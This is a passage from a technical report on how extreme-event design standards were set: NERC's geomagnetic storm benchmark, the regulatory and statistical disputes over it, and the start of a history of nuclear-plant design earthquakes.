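
### What a utility must do

The duties appear in the current version of NERC's standard, TPL-007-4, *Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events*. They apply to grids with earthed transformers above 200,000 volts. The organizations that plan these grids must simulate the scaled storm at least once every 60 months, under both high and low demand. They must assume that harmonics have caused some equipment to disconnect.

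The grid passes if it avoids voltage collapse, cascading failure and uncontrolled separation into islands in the simulation. It may lose power stations during the storm, and operators may deliberately cut off customers to save the rest of the system, though they should keep the cuts as small as they can. The test allows these losses because the harm FERC named in 2013 was an uncontrolled failure of the grid, not every interruption of supply.

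In a separate check, planners calculate the storm current in each transformer and give the result to its owner. If the current reaches 75 amperes per phase (large grids carry power on three conductors, or phases), the owner has 24 months to work out how hot the transformer would become. The drafters first calculated that metal parts would reach 150°C at this current. According to FERC, they corrected an error in June 2016 and raised the figure to 172°C, but kept the 75-ampere threshold because the new figure was still below the 200°C limit in an industry guide. The correction reduced the apparent margin from 50°C to 28°C.

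Critics thought that requiring a heating study only at 75 amperes or more would leave too many transformers unchecked. Gaunt, who had studied past transformer failures, recommended 15 amperes. The Foundation for Resilient Societies, an advocacy group, calculated that only two of about 560 extra-high-voltage transformers in PJM, a large grid region in the eastern United States, would need a heating study. In Maine only one would, but a storm of 20 V/km would raise the number to eight. The low counts don't prove that the threshold was wrong, since most of the transformers might be safe, but the Maine figures show that the number studied depends heavily on the V/km assumed for the benchmark storm. FERC found the evidence from past failures inconclusive, accepted 75 amperes and asked for further study.

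If a grid fails the simulation, the utility must produce a corrective action plan within a year of the assessment. The plan must schedule changes such as new operating procedures within two years and new hardware within four, unless the utility gets an extension.

### The dispute before FERC

FERC announced in May 2015 that it intended to approve the standard but did not want the benchmark to depend entirely on averages. It suggested that utilities test their grids twice, once at 8 V/km and once at 20 V/km. The higher figure came from a 2012 study that NERC had cited in an earlier report. That study used unaveraged readings from individual observatories and extended its curves by eye.

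NERC answered that 20 V/km would consistently overestimate a 100-year storm. The electricity industry's trade associations agreed, arguing that a peak covers a small area and fades quickly with distance. A simulation that applied it everywhere would therefore describe an impossible storm and could make customers pay for protection they didn't need. As an alternative, they suggested to FERC moving a local "hot spot" around the map to see which positions caused trouble.

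On the other side, several groups asked for 20 V/km, and others wanted the benchmark based on the 1859 storm or a severe storm in 1921. These complaints differed because anyone asking for 20 V/km could accept a 100-year storm and object only to measuring it over such a large area, while a standard based on 1859 might require a longer return period. NERC cited estimates, based on the Dst index, that a storm the size of the 1859 one occurs between once in 70 years and once in 600 years, and concluded that it was probably rarer than a 100-year event. Gaunt agreed, while arguing that the benchmark might be too weak.

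David Roodman, a researcher who had reviewed the evidence on extreme storms, took neither side. He thought 8 V/km was suitably cautious, except perhaps in the southernmost United States, but considered it unrealistic to assume that the field would have the same strength and direction everywhere. Real storms have hot spots within larger areas of weaker field. Roodman therefore asked FERC to require "a much larger array of events for simulation". This would have captured differences in storm pattern that a single number cannot, and the most harmful pattern may vary from grid to grid.

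In September 2016, FERC approved the 8 V/km benchmark in Order 830 and gave NERC 18 months to produce a new definition that did not rely on averaged data alone. FERC's best evidence was a 2015 paper by Pulkkinen and colleagues, some of whom had helped write the benchmark. The paper called the choice of a 500 km area "subjective" and described the work as only a beginning. FERC concluded that averaging was too new in this field to be the standard's only basis.

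But FERC also accepted the industry's argument that applying the highest local value across an entire region could overstate the danger. It declined to choose a number for the hot spots, partly because a reanalysis by Los Alamos National Laboratory had suggested that 20 V/km might be too high. It said critics had only speculated that using North American data would lead to a stronger benchmark storm, and noted that they disagreed among themselves about the size of the historic ones. FERC did adopt a weaker version of Roodman's request. It ordered a research programme to consider questions including whether one storm record was enough, and required utilities to collect measurements that could test the models.

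### The supplemental storm

NERC responded with a second design event of 12 V/km, described in its *Supplemental Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Description* (2017). The drafters used the same European network, extended the data to 2015, and treated each observatory separately. They also studied four local peaks recorded in Denmark, Greenland, Svalbard and Alaska during storms in 1989, 2003 and 2015. These peaks lasted two to five minutes and seemed to cover a band about 100 km from north to south and 500 km from east to west. To imitate them, they scaled up a five-minute stretch of the Ottawa record.

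| Choice | Benchmark storm | Supplemental storm | How the drafters settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return period | 100 years | 100 years | Judgment, by comparison with wind and ice |
| Magnetic data | Northern Europe, 1993–2013 | Northern Europe, 1993–2015 | Availability of accurate records |
| Ground | Quebec model | Quebec model | Convenience, with a local adjustment |
| Area | Average over squares 500 km wide | Individual observatories | Judgment about which harms to cover |
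| Reference level | 8 V/km | 12 V/km | Statistics, then a judgment to use the high end |
| Time profile | Ottawa, March 1989 | The same, with a stronger five-minute peak | Heating calculations and observed peaks |
| Current that triggers a heating study | 75 amperes per phase | 85 amperes per phase | Heating calculations |

The benchmark and supplemental storms both have a nominal return period of 100 years, and their strengths differ mainly because the drafters measured them over different areas. A "100-year storm" therefore has no definite strength until someone specifies an area, as was true of wind pressure on the Forth Bridge. The drafters also used different rules for the two storms. They set the supplemental storm at 12 V/km, roughly the upper 95% limit of their fitted models. The same rule would have made the benchmark about 6 V/km instead of 8, half the strength of the supplemental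 storm.

Planners can apply 12 V/km, scaled to their location, across the whole area they manage, or confine it to a 100 by 500 km band and use the benchmark everywhere else. They can also use another method. NERC allowed these options because it had studied so few local peaks that it considered their dimensions reasonable but not definitive.

NERC's new version of the standard required utilities to test their systems against the supplemental storm but not to fix the weaknesses they found. If the simulation showed a cascading failure, the utility only had to evaluate possible actions. NERC told FERC that requiring repairs would be premature. It expected cautious planners to apply the 12 V/km peak everywhere, which would in effect replace the benchmark with the supplemental storm. It also argued that software for modelling local peaks was largely untried and that repairs made for the benchmark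 would help against local peaks anyway. The trade associations added that the costs might exceed the benefits. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that runs hydroelectric dams, disagreed, arguing that finding weaknesses without correcting them was a poor use of money.

FERC sided with the Bureau in November 2018. FERC's *Geomagnetic Disturbance Reliability Standard* (2018), also known as Order 851, approved the new version but gave NERC 12 months to make corrective plans compulsory for the supplemental storm too. Without that change, a utility could have found a repair necessary and not made it. To the complaint that the size of a local peak was uncertain, FERC replied that the 500 km squares behind the benchmark were uncertain as well, yet NERC already required repairs based on them. The standard also didn't require planners to apply the peak everywhere. FERC also stopped utilities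 from extending their own deadlines when they judged a delay to be beyond their control. They would now need permission for each extension.

The reply about uncertainty is persuasive because NERC had built both storms from much the same evidence. NERC could reasonably have argued that local damage mattered less than a regional collapse, or that the repairs cost too much, but those arguments would have been about the purpose of the standard, not about whether the science was too weak to act on.

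Nobody commented on the revised version, TPL-007-4, and FERC (2020) approved it that March. It changed the rules on repairs and deadlines but kept the two storms at 8 and 12 V/km. Archer, a consultancy that advises utilities, says in its note *TPL-007-4* (2024) that the requirements for corrective plans took effect on 1 January 2024. That was more than ten years after Order 779, and a utility that completed a plan that day would still have had until 2028 to install new hardware. As of July 2024, none of Archer's clients had been audited under the standard.

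TPL-007-4 was still the current version in May 2026, when FERC (2026) estimated that reviewing and keeping the required records would cost the industry about $5 million a year, excluding any new equipment. Utilities were also preparing for further assessments. In April, Sliwa (2026), in *TPL-007-4 Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events*, told companies in the PJM region to expect a request for substation and transformer details, which PJM needed to update its model of storm currents.

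## How the extrapolation to a once-in-a-century storm was disputed

NERC's drafters estimated their two 100-year storms from only 21 to 23 years of readings, and a 23-year record has only about a 21% chance of containing such a storm. They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates the probability of events larger than any yet observed. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory did the same with readings from the same European network and estimated a considerably stronger storm.

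### Two ways to extrapolate

One method keeps only the highest reading from each year. If the years are independent and the process isn't changing, the distribution of these maxima approaches a known family of curves, almost regardless of how the ordinary readings behave. Each curve has three parameters. The position is μ, the spread is σ, and the tail shape, ξ, determines how slowly the probability of ever larger events declines. The T-year level is then:

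x = μ + (σ/ξ) × [(−ln(1 − 1/T))^(−ξ) − 1]

NERC fitted this curve to 21 yearly maxima of the field averaged over large areas and got μ = 1.4499, σ = 0.4297 and ξ = 0.0305. The formula gives about 3.6 V/km for T = 100.

This method wastes data. A year with five severe storms contributes one number, and so does a quiet year with none. The other method uses every event above a chosen threshold, u, and fits a curve to the excesses, the amounts by which the events exceed it. If λ is the average number of such events per year, the T-year level is:

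x = u + (σ/ξ) × [(λT)^ξ − 1]

The analyst has to choose a threshold high enough that ordinary storms don't determine the shape of the curve, but low enough to leave enough events to fit one. NERC tried a range of thresholds on the averaged data and chose the lowest at which the estimates stayed nearly constant. The analyst also has to group readings from the same storm, because the method assumes independent events and a storm can produce hundreds of high readings in one night.

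The sign of ξ determines how the curve behaves at long return periods. If ξ is negative, the curve has a ceiling that no event can exceed. If ξ is zero, each tenfold increase in the return period adds the same amount to the level. If ξ is positive, there is no ceiling and each tenfold increase adds more than the one before. Both signs can occur in closely related data. *C-SWIM* (2026), a study of the threat that solar particles pose to satellites, found a ξ of −0.05 for the total dose of particles above 5 million electronvolts and +0.09 for those above 100 million, so the fitted curve has a ceiling for the wider group of particles but not for the most energetic ones.

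### How much depends on the tail shape

In the single-observatory readings used for the supplemental storm, NERC found 143 events above 2 V/km in 23 years, or about 6.2 a year. It estimated σ at 0.592 and ξ at 0.077. At that rate, a century would bring about 622 such events, so the 100-year level is 2 + (0.592/0.077) × (622^0.077 − 1), or about 6.9 V/km.

The estimate of ξ has a standard error of 0.093, which is larger than the estimate itself. The table shows the results for other values of ξ, with σ held fixed.

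| Tail shape ξ | 100-year level (V/km) | 10,000-year level (V/km) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.016 (one standard error lower) | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| 0.077 (NERC's estimate) | 6.9 | 12.3 |
| 0.170 (one standard error higher) | 8.9 | 21.3 |
| 0.263 (two standard errors higher) | 12.0 | 40.8 |

The highest figure is about twice the lowest at 100 years and five times the lowest at 10,000 years, although every row is a plausible reading of the same 143 events. If ξ were two standard errors below NERC's estimate, it would be −0.109, and no storm could exceed 7.4 V/km. The table is only a rough guide to the uncertainty because a fit with a higher ξ usually has a lower σ, which partly offsets the effect. NERC's full calculation gave a 95% interval of 5.4 to 11.9 V/km for the 100-year level.

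Engineers sometimes need a return period longer than a century. *Modeling the 10,000-Year Geomagnetic Disturbance Scenarios Based on Extreme Value Analysis* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2020) estimated the size of a 10,000-year storm for nuclear plants and critical substations in China. It used 24 years of readings from an observatory near Beijing, where the largest magnetic disturbance was 547 nanoteslas (nT). The central estimate was 910 nT, with a 95% interval from −120 to 1,930. The lower limit is meaningless, because a disturbance can't be smaller than zero and a 10,000-year disturbance should be at least as large as the largest in 24 years. The limit is this low because the method assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions.

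Liu and colleagues designed for the upper limit, 1,930 nT. They compared it with a separate physical estimate of the largest possible magnetic storm, which gave a maximum of 2,150 nT at that observatory. The physical maximum was useful because the statistics alone barely constrained the answer. A regulator estimating a 10,000-year AI failure from a few years of incident reports would have no such maximum to use.

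### NERC's four models

NERC applied both methods to the averaged and the single-observatory data, with and without an allowance for the solar cycle. Solar activity rises and falls over about 11 years, so the assumption that every year is alike does not hold. The table gives NERC's estimates of the 100-year level in V/km, with 95% intervals in brackets. The threshold was 1 V/km for the averaged data and 2 V/km for single observatories.

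| Model | Averaged over area | Single observatories |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly maxima | 3.6 (2.7–10.3) | 6.9 (5.2–11.4) |
| Yearly maxima with solar cycle | 4.0 (2.9–12.3) | 7.1 (5.5–18) |
| Excesses over a threshold | 3.4 (2.7–5.6) | 6.9 (5.4–11.9) |
| Excesses with solar cycle | 3.7 (3.0–5.8) | 7.0 (5.5–11.7) |

These intervals come from NERC's preferred method, profile likelihood, which includes every 100-year level that fits the data nearly as well as the best estimate. They extend much further above the best estimate than below it because it is easier to rule out a weak 100-year storm than a very strong one with two decades of readings.

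The central estimates barely differ within each column, but the upper limits for the averaged data range from 5.6 to 12.3 V/km. NERC preferred the last model because it accounted for the solar cycle and used more of the data. The adopted benchmark of 8 V/km is nearly 40% above that model's upper limit of 5.77 V/km. However, 8 V/km falls inside the intervals of both models based on yearly maxima, so the margin disappears if the analyst chooses either of those models instead.

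NERC's preference was reasonable, because using more events usually gives a better estimate and the solar-cycle term clearly improved the fit to the averaged data. But the narrower interval is only as reliable as the curve used to calculate it, and the 21 years of readings cover only about two solar cycles. NERC's tests on the yearly maxima also could not distinguish ξ from zero, so they did not settle whether the tail had an upper limit.

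The supplemental level of 12 V/km matches the upper limits of the two threshold models but is well below the 18 V/km upper limit of the yearly-maxima model with a solar cycle. NERC calculated that 18 V/km limit for the most active part of the cycle.

### The Los Alamos reanalysis

Rivera and Backhaus (2015), in *Review of the GMD Benchmark Event in TPL-007-1*, examined NERC's draft of 5 December 2014. They criticized the curves that NERC's drafters extended by eye, not the fitted models above. They used up to 20 years of readings from each of eight observatories in the IMAGE network, along with NERC's model of Quebec's rock, and did not average over area. Their 100-year levels ranged from 8.4 to 16.6 V/km across the observatories, which is not a confidence interval, with a mean of 13.2 V/km.

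Rivera and Backhaus compared their result with NERC's 8 V/km, but that figure is an average over a 500 km square. It would be fairer to compare it with NERC's later estimate for single observatories, about 7 V/km, or with the supplemental storm of 12 V/km. Their mean of 13.2 V/km is almost double the estimate of 7, and spatial averaging can't explain that gap.

Part of the dispute was over what counts as one event. According to Rivera and Backhaus, the draft treated every ten-second reading as a separate event. Because a storm builds to a peak and then fades, this method counts many middling readings for each high one, which makes the probability of strong fields appear to fall too quickly as field strength increases. They found that readings at one observatory no longer resembled each other when taken more than about two minutes apart, so they counted a reading as an event only if it was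 the highest within two minutes on either side.

Their choice of a two-minute window also affected the answer. One of their reviewers, Pascal Van Hentenryck of Brown University, asked what would happen if they changed it. They tried every window from ten seconds to a day, and the 100-year level kept rising as the window lengthened. They kept two minutes because strong fields lasted about one minute on average, and a much longer window would have discarded real events. NERC's later fits grouped readings over at least a day, which avoided the error Rivera and Backhaus found in the draft. Those fits still gave about 7 V/km, which suggests how events were counted was not the main cause of the gap.

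The assumed shape of the tail probably matters more. Rivera and Backhaus fitted a power law to the strongest events at each observatory. Under a power law, multiplying the field by a given factor always divides its probability by the same amount. When they tested longer windows, the curve settled near an inverse cube. The chance of exceeding a given field then falls with the square of that field, which corresponds to a ξ of about 0.5, whereas the highest ξ in any of NERC's models was 0.19. With a ξ of 0.5, a 10,000-year storm would be ten times as strong as a 100-year one, or about 130 V/km. Rivera and Backhaus did not extrapolate that far, and they defended the power law only for fields less than ten times those in the data.

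Another step probably made their result too high. They looked for the field that a single event had a 1-in-26-million chance of exceeding, because a century contains about 26 million two-minute periods. But events under their definition are always more than two minutes apart, so a century must contain fewer than 26 million. If events were four minutes apart on average, an inverse-cube curve would put the 100-year level at about 9 V/km instead of 13. Earl Lawrence, a reviewer at Los Alamos, had asked about the frequency of events in this calculation and why the researchers had not used the standard extreme value curves. The researchers had fitted power laws because NERC's own approach had suggested it, but they agreed that the standard curves were a valid approach and recommended extreme value analysis for future work.

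Unlike NERC's preferred model, the Los Alamos calculation didn't account separately for the solar cycle. Accounting for it raised NERC's estimates slightly, so this difference doesn't explain why the Los Alamos figure was higher.

### Whether larger storms behave like smaller ones

Both teams assumed that the largest storms follow the same physics as the ones in the record. Rivera and Backhaus stated this assumption but found evidence against it in the way storms weaken towards the equator. NERC's latitude factor, which falls tenfold between 60° and 40°, comes from recent storms, most of them much weaker than the storm of 1859.

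Rivera and Backhaus sorted 122 storms from 1980 to 2011 by Dst, the index of overall storm strength, and measured how fast the magnetic field changed at each latitude. For moderate storms, NERC's curve was about right or too high. For stronger storms, a peak appeared at 52° geomagnetic latitude, roughly that of New York City. The disturbance there was 2.5 and 3.2 times what NERC's curve implied in the two strongest storms, and about twice what it implied, on average, in the next seven.

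They explained the peak by the movement of the auroral electrojet, a current high in the atmosphere that causes much of the magnetic disturbance on the ground. It normally lies near 60° latitude but shifts towards the equator in severe storms. They recommended doubling NERC's factor at middle latitudes until someone built a physical model of the electrojet. At 52°, on ground like Quebec's, this would raise the benchmark from 3.2 to 6.3 V/km. They based the recommendation on the group of seven because the two most extreme figures each come from a single storm.

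The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, later commissioned a review from NASA. EPRI's *Review of Peer-Reviewed Research Regarding the Effects of Geomagnetic Latitude* (2019) covered two newer papers, including one by Woodroffe and colleagues that also sorted storms by Dst. Both found that the field fell roughly tenfold between 60° and 40°, and the review concluded that NERC's factors needed no immediate change. This is weaker support than it seems, because both papers used essentially the same observations as the earlier studies, and one of the review's three investigators, Pulkkinen, had co-written some of the work behind NERC's factors. A tenfold drop is also compatible with the Los Alamos finding, since the field could stay high down to 52° and then fall steeply. The review also said that the real curve was more complicated than NERC's and varied with storm strength.

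The same review pointed out that NERC based the benchmark's 8 V/km on averages over large areas but derived the latitude factor from single observatories. Most of the world has too few observatories for anyone to calculate a latitude factor from such averages.

*Comparison of the modelled geoelectric fields of the Carrington and Halloween storms* (Viljanen, 2026) supports the idea that the danger zone moves, reproducing a global statistical model in which the fastest magnetic changes occur closer to the equator as the return period lengthens. Viljanen warns that statistical extrapolation may fail for extraordinary events and can't show the field across a region at one moment, which engineers need to calculate currents. He therefore used a physical simulation of the 1859 storm, often called the Carrington event, to calculate the electric field it would produce in northern Europe. On average,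 the field was 6.7 times as strong as in the October 2003 storm, ranging from 1.4 to 20.4 times depending on the place.

This approach moves the uncertainty into the simulation, which other researchers had built to reproduce a magnetic record from a single observatory, at Colaba in India. Love and Mursula (2024), in *Challenging ring-current models of the Carrington storm*, argue that electric currents other than the one most researchers had assumed may have strongly affected that record, and that several prominent studies of the storm need reconsidering. Viljanen also notes that the simulation can't reproduce substorms, the bursts of auroral activity behind many power-grid problems, so it may understate the field.

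### How often a storm like 1859 returns

Another way to estimate the chance of an extreme storm is to count past ones, which requires no assumption about the tail. Love (2012), in *Credible occurrence probabilities for extreme geophysical events*, gives a simple formula for the uncertainty. If k events have occurred in t years, the yearly rate probably lies between these limits:

(√k − z/2)²/t and (√k + z/2)²/t

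Setting z to 1 gives a 68% interval, and setting it to 2 gives a 95% interval. One storm of the 1859 class in the 153 years to 2012 gives limits of 0.25/153 and 2.25/153 per year, or once in 612 years and once in 68 years. This matches the range of 70 to 600 years that NERC cited when it concluded that the 1859 storm was probably rarer than a 100-year event.

That range is only a 68% interval. At 95%, the upper limit is once in 38 years and the lower limit is zero, so a single event can't rule out the possibility that such storms almost never happen. Starting the count in the year of the storm also tends to make such storms look more frequent than they are.

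Later estimates vary widely with the statistical model. Some put the chance of a storm like 1859 below 2% per decade, or once in about 500 years or more. Viljanen's *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, citing Riley and Love (2017), puts it at about 10% per decade, or about once in 95 years, with fairly large uncertainties. Love also reanalysed storms using records from the early 1900s onwards, whereas earlier studies had begun in the 1950s. PreventionWeb's *The chance of storms just doubled* reports the finding that powerful storms may be twice as likely as scientists had thought. If the 10% figure is right, the 1859 storm was roughly a 100-year event, and a 100-year benchmark should be about as strong.

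### What newer ground surveys have changed

The largest advance since NERC set the benchmark has been in knowledge of how the ground responds to magnetic changes. Rivera and Backhaus had noticed that the USGS's highest value for the electrical resistance of one rock layer beneath the Cascade and Sierra mountains was nearly a thousand times its lowest. They suggested that utilities without better data should assume the worst case. Surveyors have since measured the ground's response at well over a thousand sites across the United States.

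Love, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping a Carrington storm*, combined measurements from 1,616 of these sites with magnetic records of 40 storms to map the electric fields that a storm like the one in 1859 would produce. They estimate 30.3 V/km at one site in Virginia (68% interval 19.4 to 47.2) and 0.05 V/km at another. Many places in the East and Midwest would exceed 5 V/km. When they checked their method against voltages measured on 30 long lines, the errors were about 18%.

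NERC's formula gives much lower figures for Virginia. At a geomagnetic latitude of 48°, about that of northern Virginia, the latitude factor is 0.25. Even with the highest ground factor in NERC's tables, the benchmark storm comes to 2.3 V/km and the supplemental storm to 3.6 V/km. In a USGS article (2025), Love warned that a severe storm might be much more dangerous than power companies have planned for.

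The comparison somewhat exaggerates the shortfall. A storm like the one in 1859 may be rarer than the benchmark storm, and 30 V/km is the estimate for one unusually resistive site. The voltage on a transmission line depends on the field along its whole length, and a long line may cross ground where the field is weak. American grids have probably experienced very high local fields before. Love estimates that the March 1989 storm produced almost 22 V/km in Virginia, according to Space Weather Archive's *Rocks and Soil Electrified by the May 10th Superstorm*. *Magnetic storms and geoelectric hazards* (2026) recounts that the 1989 storm blacked out Quebec but only interfered with power systems in the United States. The new maps are stronger evidence against using one ground factor for a whole region than against the 8 V/km figure itself.

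Verma, Bor and colleagues (2026), in *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid*, calculated what such fields would do to equipment. For each survey site and transmission line, they fitted a lognormal curve to the peaks of 92 past storms. The tail of a lognormal curve eventually falls faster than any power law's. They estimate that a 100-year storm would cost Virginia $145.5 million a day and a 250-year storm $230.6 million. These figures cover only damage from overheated transformers and leave out the voltage collapse that NERC's standard is chiefly meant to prevent. They also assumed the chances of transformer failure and did not check them against Virginia's own transformers.

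Verma and colleagues' 100-year scenario gives each line its own 100-year voltage. They acknowledge that this does not represent any single storm. A real storm would hit some lines harder than others, and a grid might never experience all those voltages at once. An analyst who fits each location separately can therefore describe the hazard at each one accurately and still lack a realistic event to simulate.

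### What the May 2024 storm tested

Researchers got much better measurements of the storm of 10 and 11 May 2024 than of any earlier storm. Viljanen describes it as equal to the October 2003 storm on the Dst index. Love estimated electric fields above 10 V/km in Virginia and 9 V/km in the upper Midwest, about half the 1989 peak.

Instruments at 47 sites in the United States recorded currents during the May 2024 storm. In *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States*, Wilkerson, Wiltberger and Pulkkinen (2025) found that they could estimate the largest current at a site using a straight-line relationship with NERC's latitude and ground factors. This supports NERC's approach to ranking places by risk. It is weaker evidence for NERC's 8 V/km reference level for a 100-year storm, because a straight line fitted to one storm can have the right pattern even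 if that level is wrong. The storm was also far weaker than that of 1859, so the data are not enough to establish how latitude affects the very largest storms.

According to Viljanen, engineers measured currents of up to 30 amperes at a substation in Mexico, at a geomagnetic latitude of about 28°, where NERC's latitude factor is at its minimum.

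## How design earthquakes for nuclear plants were chosen

The Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), issued the first American rule on design earthquakes for nuclear plants in November 1973. It remains in the federal regulations as the NRC's *Seismic and Geologic Siting Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which engineers usually call Appendix A. The rule set a worst-case standard with no return period. A company that wanted to build a reactor had to work out the strongest shaking that the region's geology and history made credible at the site, then design the plant to shut down safely during it. The rule's name for this event is the safe shutdown earthquake.

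### From a list of earthquakes to a design earthquake

The severity measure is ground acceleration, stated as a fraction of g, the acceleration of gravity. At 0.1 g, the ground pushes a rigid building sideways with a force of about a tenth of its weight. Applicants reached their figure in four steps:

1. List the historical earthquakes that had affected the site or could have done so, and the active faults within 200 miles. A fault counted as active mainly if it had moved once in the past 35,000 years or repeatedly in the past 500,000.
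2. Match each earthquake to a fault or other large geological structure. Assign any that matched none to a tectonic province, a region with broadly consistent geology.
3. Move the largest earthquakes as close to the site as their sources allowed. An earthquake on a known structure went to the structure's nearest point, one from the site's own province went to the site itself, and one from another province went to the nearest point on that province's border.
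4. Estimate the acceleration each would cause at the site, and design for the largest or for 0.1 g, whichever was greater.

The third step made up for a short record. If people had felt a strong earthquake 250 miles away in 1800 and nobody could tie it to a structure, the applicant had to assume it could happen at the reactor, provided both places lay in the same province. The result depended heavily on where the province ended.

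During the design earthquake, three groups of equipment had to keep working: the vessel and pipes that hold the reactor's coolant, the systems that shut the reactor down and keep it safe, and the systems that prevent or limit a release of radiation. Parts could bend permanently if they still did their job. The rule set no numerical margin for choosing the earthquake, but applicants had to follow the steps conservatively and use a larger earthquake if the data warranted one.

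In *Seismic Hazard Review for the Systematic Evaluation Program*, an internal NRC review, Reiter and Jackson (1983) pointed out that this method ignored how often earthquakes occur and gave no way to describe uncertainty. They thought it relied too much on judgment to deserve its usual name, "deterministic".

### Disputes over provinces

A staff member at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later compiled case histories for the agency, covering 32 nuclear sites and a uranium waste dam from 1971 to 1990. The staff member had worked on all 33 cases and chose them to illustrate problems, so they are better evidence of how the rule went wrong than of how often it did.

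In a hearing that began in 1976 on the Indian Point plant, about 30 miles north of New York City, three sides proposed different maps of the region's geological provinces. The plant's owners placed it in a narrow belt of rock running from northern Maryland to southeastern New York. The NRC's staff placed it in a much larger New England–Piedmont province. New York's geological survey and a citizens' group wanted a single province covering most of the Appalachians, which would have meant treating two damaging earthquakes, in Massachusetts in 1755 and Virginia in 1897, as if they had occurred near the plant. The first two maps supported a design acceleration of 0.15 g. The third supported 0.25 g, based on earthquakes that were already known. Most of the appeal board accepted the owners' map, and a minority preferred the staff's. The board also criticized the NRC for not publishing a map with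 the rule.

The 1886 earthquake in Charleston, South Carolina, had a magnitude of about 7, while plants along the Atlantic coast were generally designed for earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 to 5.3. The NRC treated the Charleston earthquake as peculiar to that area, so applicants elsewhere did not have to assume that a similar one could occur at their sites. The agency then spent about $1 million a year for eight years on USGS investigations, which failed to identify the source. The geologists found structures like those beneath Charleston elsewhere along the coast, and researchers proposed about eleven credible explanations for the area's earthquakes. The USGS then changed its advice to say that a similar earthquake was possible elsewhere on the Atlantic seaboard, though with a low probability.

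Appendix A had no way to account for how unlikely an earthquake was. The NRC had to decide either that an earthquake like Charleston's could happen anywhere on the coast, so many plants needed a much stronger design, or that it could not, so the new advice made no difference. The NRC kept its position but commissioned a probabilistic study of the eastern United States. Geologists later found better evidence in the soil, where strong shaking can turn wet sand to liquid and leave traces. Near Charleston, they found traces of four earlier earthquakes of similar size from about the past 5,000 years. They found no comparable traces between the Carolinas and southern New Jersey, which supported the NRC's position.

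In January 1982, a smaller earthquake tested the provinces more directly. It struck New Brunswick, Canada, inside the province that the NRC's staff had drawn for much of the seaboard, and its magnitude of 5¾ exceeded the 5.3 to 5.5 that they had been using for that province. The staff documented geological differences between New Brunswick and the land farther south, and concluded that an earthquake like this one should not be assumed to occur near the American plants. One difference was a pair of faults beneath New Brunswick with no known counterpart near the plants. But according to the NRC's own review, scientists knew about those faults only because of the aftershocks. The staff may have been right, but a province can't provide a reliable upper limit if the regulator divides it whenever a larger earthquake occurs.

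Ideas about the worst possible earthquake also changed. Many experts believed that ground acceleration could not exceed 0.5 g until an instrument at Pacoima Dam in California recorded more than 1 g in 1971. In Oklahoma, the Meers Fault had almost no recorded earthquakes, but geologists found that it had ruptured twice in the past 3,000 years, probably with a magnitude of about 7 each time. The NRC checked the four nearest plant sites in 1985 and could not completely rule out a similar hidden fault within 50 miles of two of them, Comanche Peak in Texas and Arkansas Nuclear One.

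Cautious judgment sometimes worked well. When the NRC reviewed the LaSalle plant in Illinois, it required the designers to assume that the New Madrid earthquake zone reached north to Vincennes, Indiana, because the data were too uncertain to rule this out. Fifteen years later, geologists found evidence of a prehistoric earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in the region, but the plant's design was still adequate.

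### Adding up all the earthquakes

Seismic hazard analysis sums over all the earthquakes that might shake a site, instead of using only the worst one. Reiter and Jackson trace the basic method to a 1968 paper by C. Allin Cornell, an American engineer. The analyst divides the region into earthquake sources and estimates how many earthquakes each produces per year, their magnitudes and their distances from the site. A ground-motion model then gives the median shaking for each magnitude and distance, and how widely real readings scatter around that median.

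The yearly rate at which shaking at the site exceeds an acceleration a is:

H(a) = Σ ν × P(m, r) × P(shaking exceeds a, given m and r)

The sum covers every source, magnitude m and distance r. The yearly rate of earthquakes from a source is ν, and P(m, r) is the share of them with that magnitude and distance. Repeating the sum for many values of a gives a hazard curve, which shows how often the site will experience each level of shaking.

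Suppose a site has only two sources, and each produces earthquakes of one size at one distance. A nearby fault produces a moderate earthquake once every 1,000 years on average, with median shaking of 0.2 g at the site. A distant zone produces a large earthquake once every 200 years on average, with median shaking of only 0.05 g at the site. For both sources, one standard deviation of scatter around the median is a factor of two, so about 16% of earthquakes on the nearby fault will cause more than 0.4 g at the site, and about 2% will cause more than 0.8 g. The table gives the rounded results.

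| Acceleration | From nearby fault (times per million years) | From distant zone (times per million years) | Total (times per million years) | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 g | 841 | 793 | 1,635 | 610 years |
| 0.2 g | 500 | 114 | 614 | 1,600 years |
| 0.4 g | 159 | 7 | 165 | 6,000 years |
| 0.8 g | 23 | 0.2 | 23 | 44,000 years |

The two sources contribute almost equally to the risk of 0.1 g shaking, but almost all the risk of 0.8 g comes from the nearby fault. An engineer who designed for the larger median would choose 0.2 g, which shaking at the site would exceed about once in 1,600 years.

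The scatter has a very large effect on the estimated frequency of rare shaking. If one standard deviation were a factor of 1.5 instead of two, the return period of 0.8 g would rise from 44,000 years to about 3 million, even with the same earthquakes. Because the scatter in this model has no upper limit, the hazard curve never reaches zero, which causes difficulties at very low probabilities.

### The Livermore and EPRI studies

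In the 1980s, two large projects applied this method to nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government laboratory, to carry out one. It recommended that the industry conduct its own, and EPRI did so. Both projects published their main results in 1989. They had largely the same earthquake record to work from, and both relied on specialists to fill the gaps in it.

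Their estimates differed widely. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990) used each study's hazard curves to calculate the yearly chance that an earthquake would damage a reactor's core. For the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the mean estimate was about 1 in 13,000 with Livermore's curves and 1 in 320,000 with EPRI's, a 25-fold difference. For the Surry plant in Virginia, it was about 1 in 8,000 with Livermore's and 1 in 40,000 with EPRI's. Both calculations used the same engineering models of the plants, so the differences came from the earthquake estimates.

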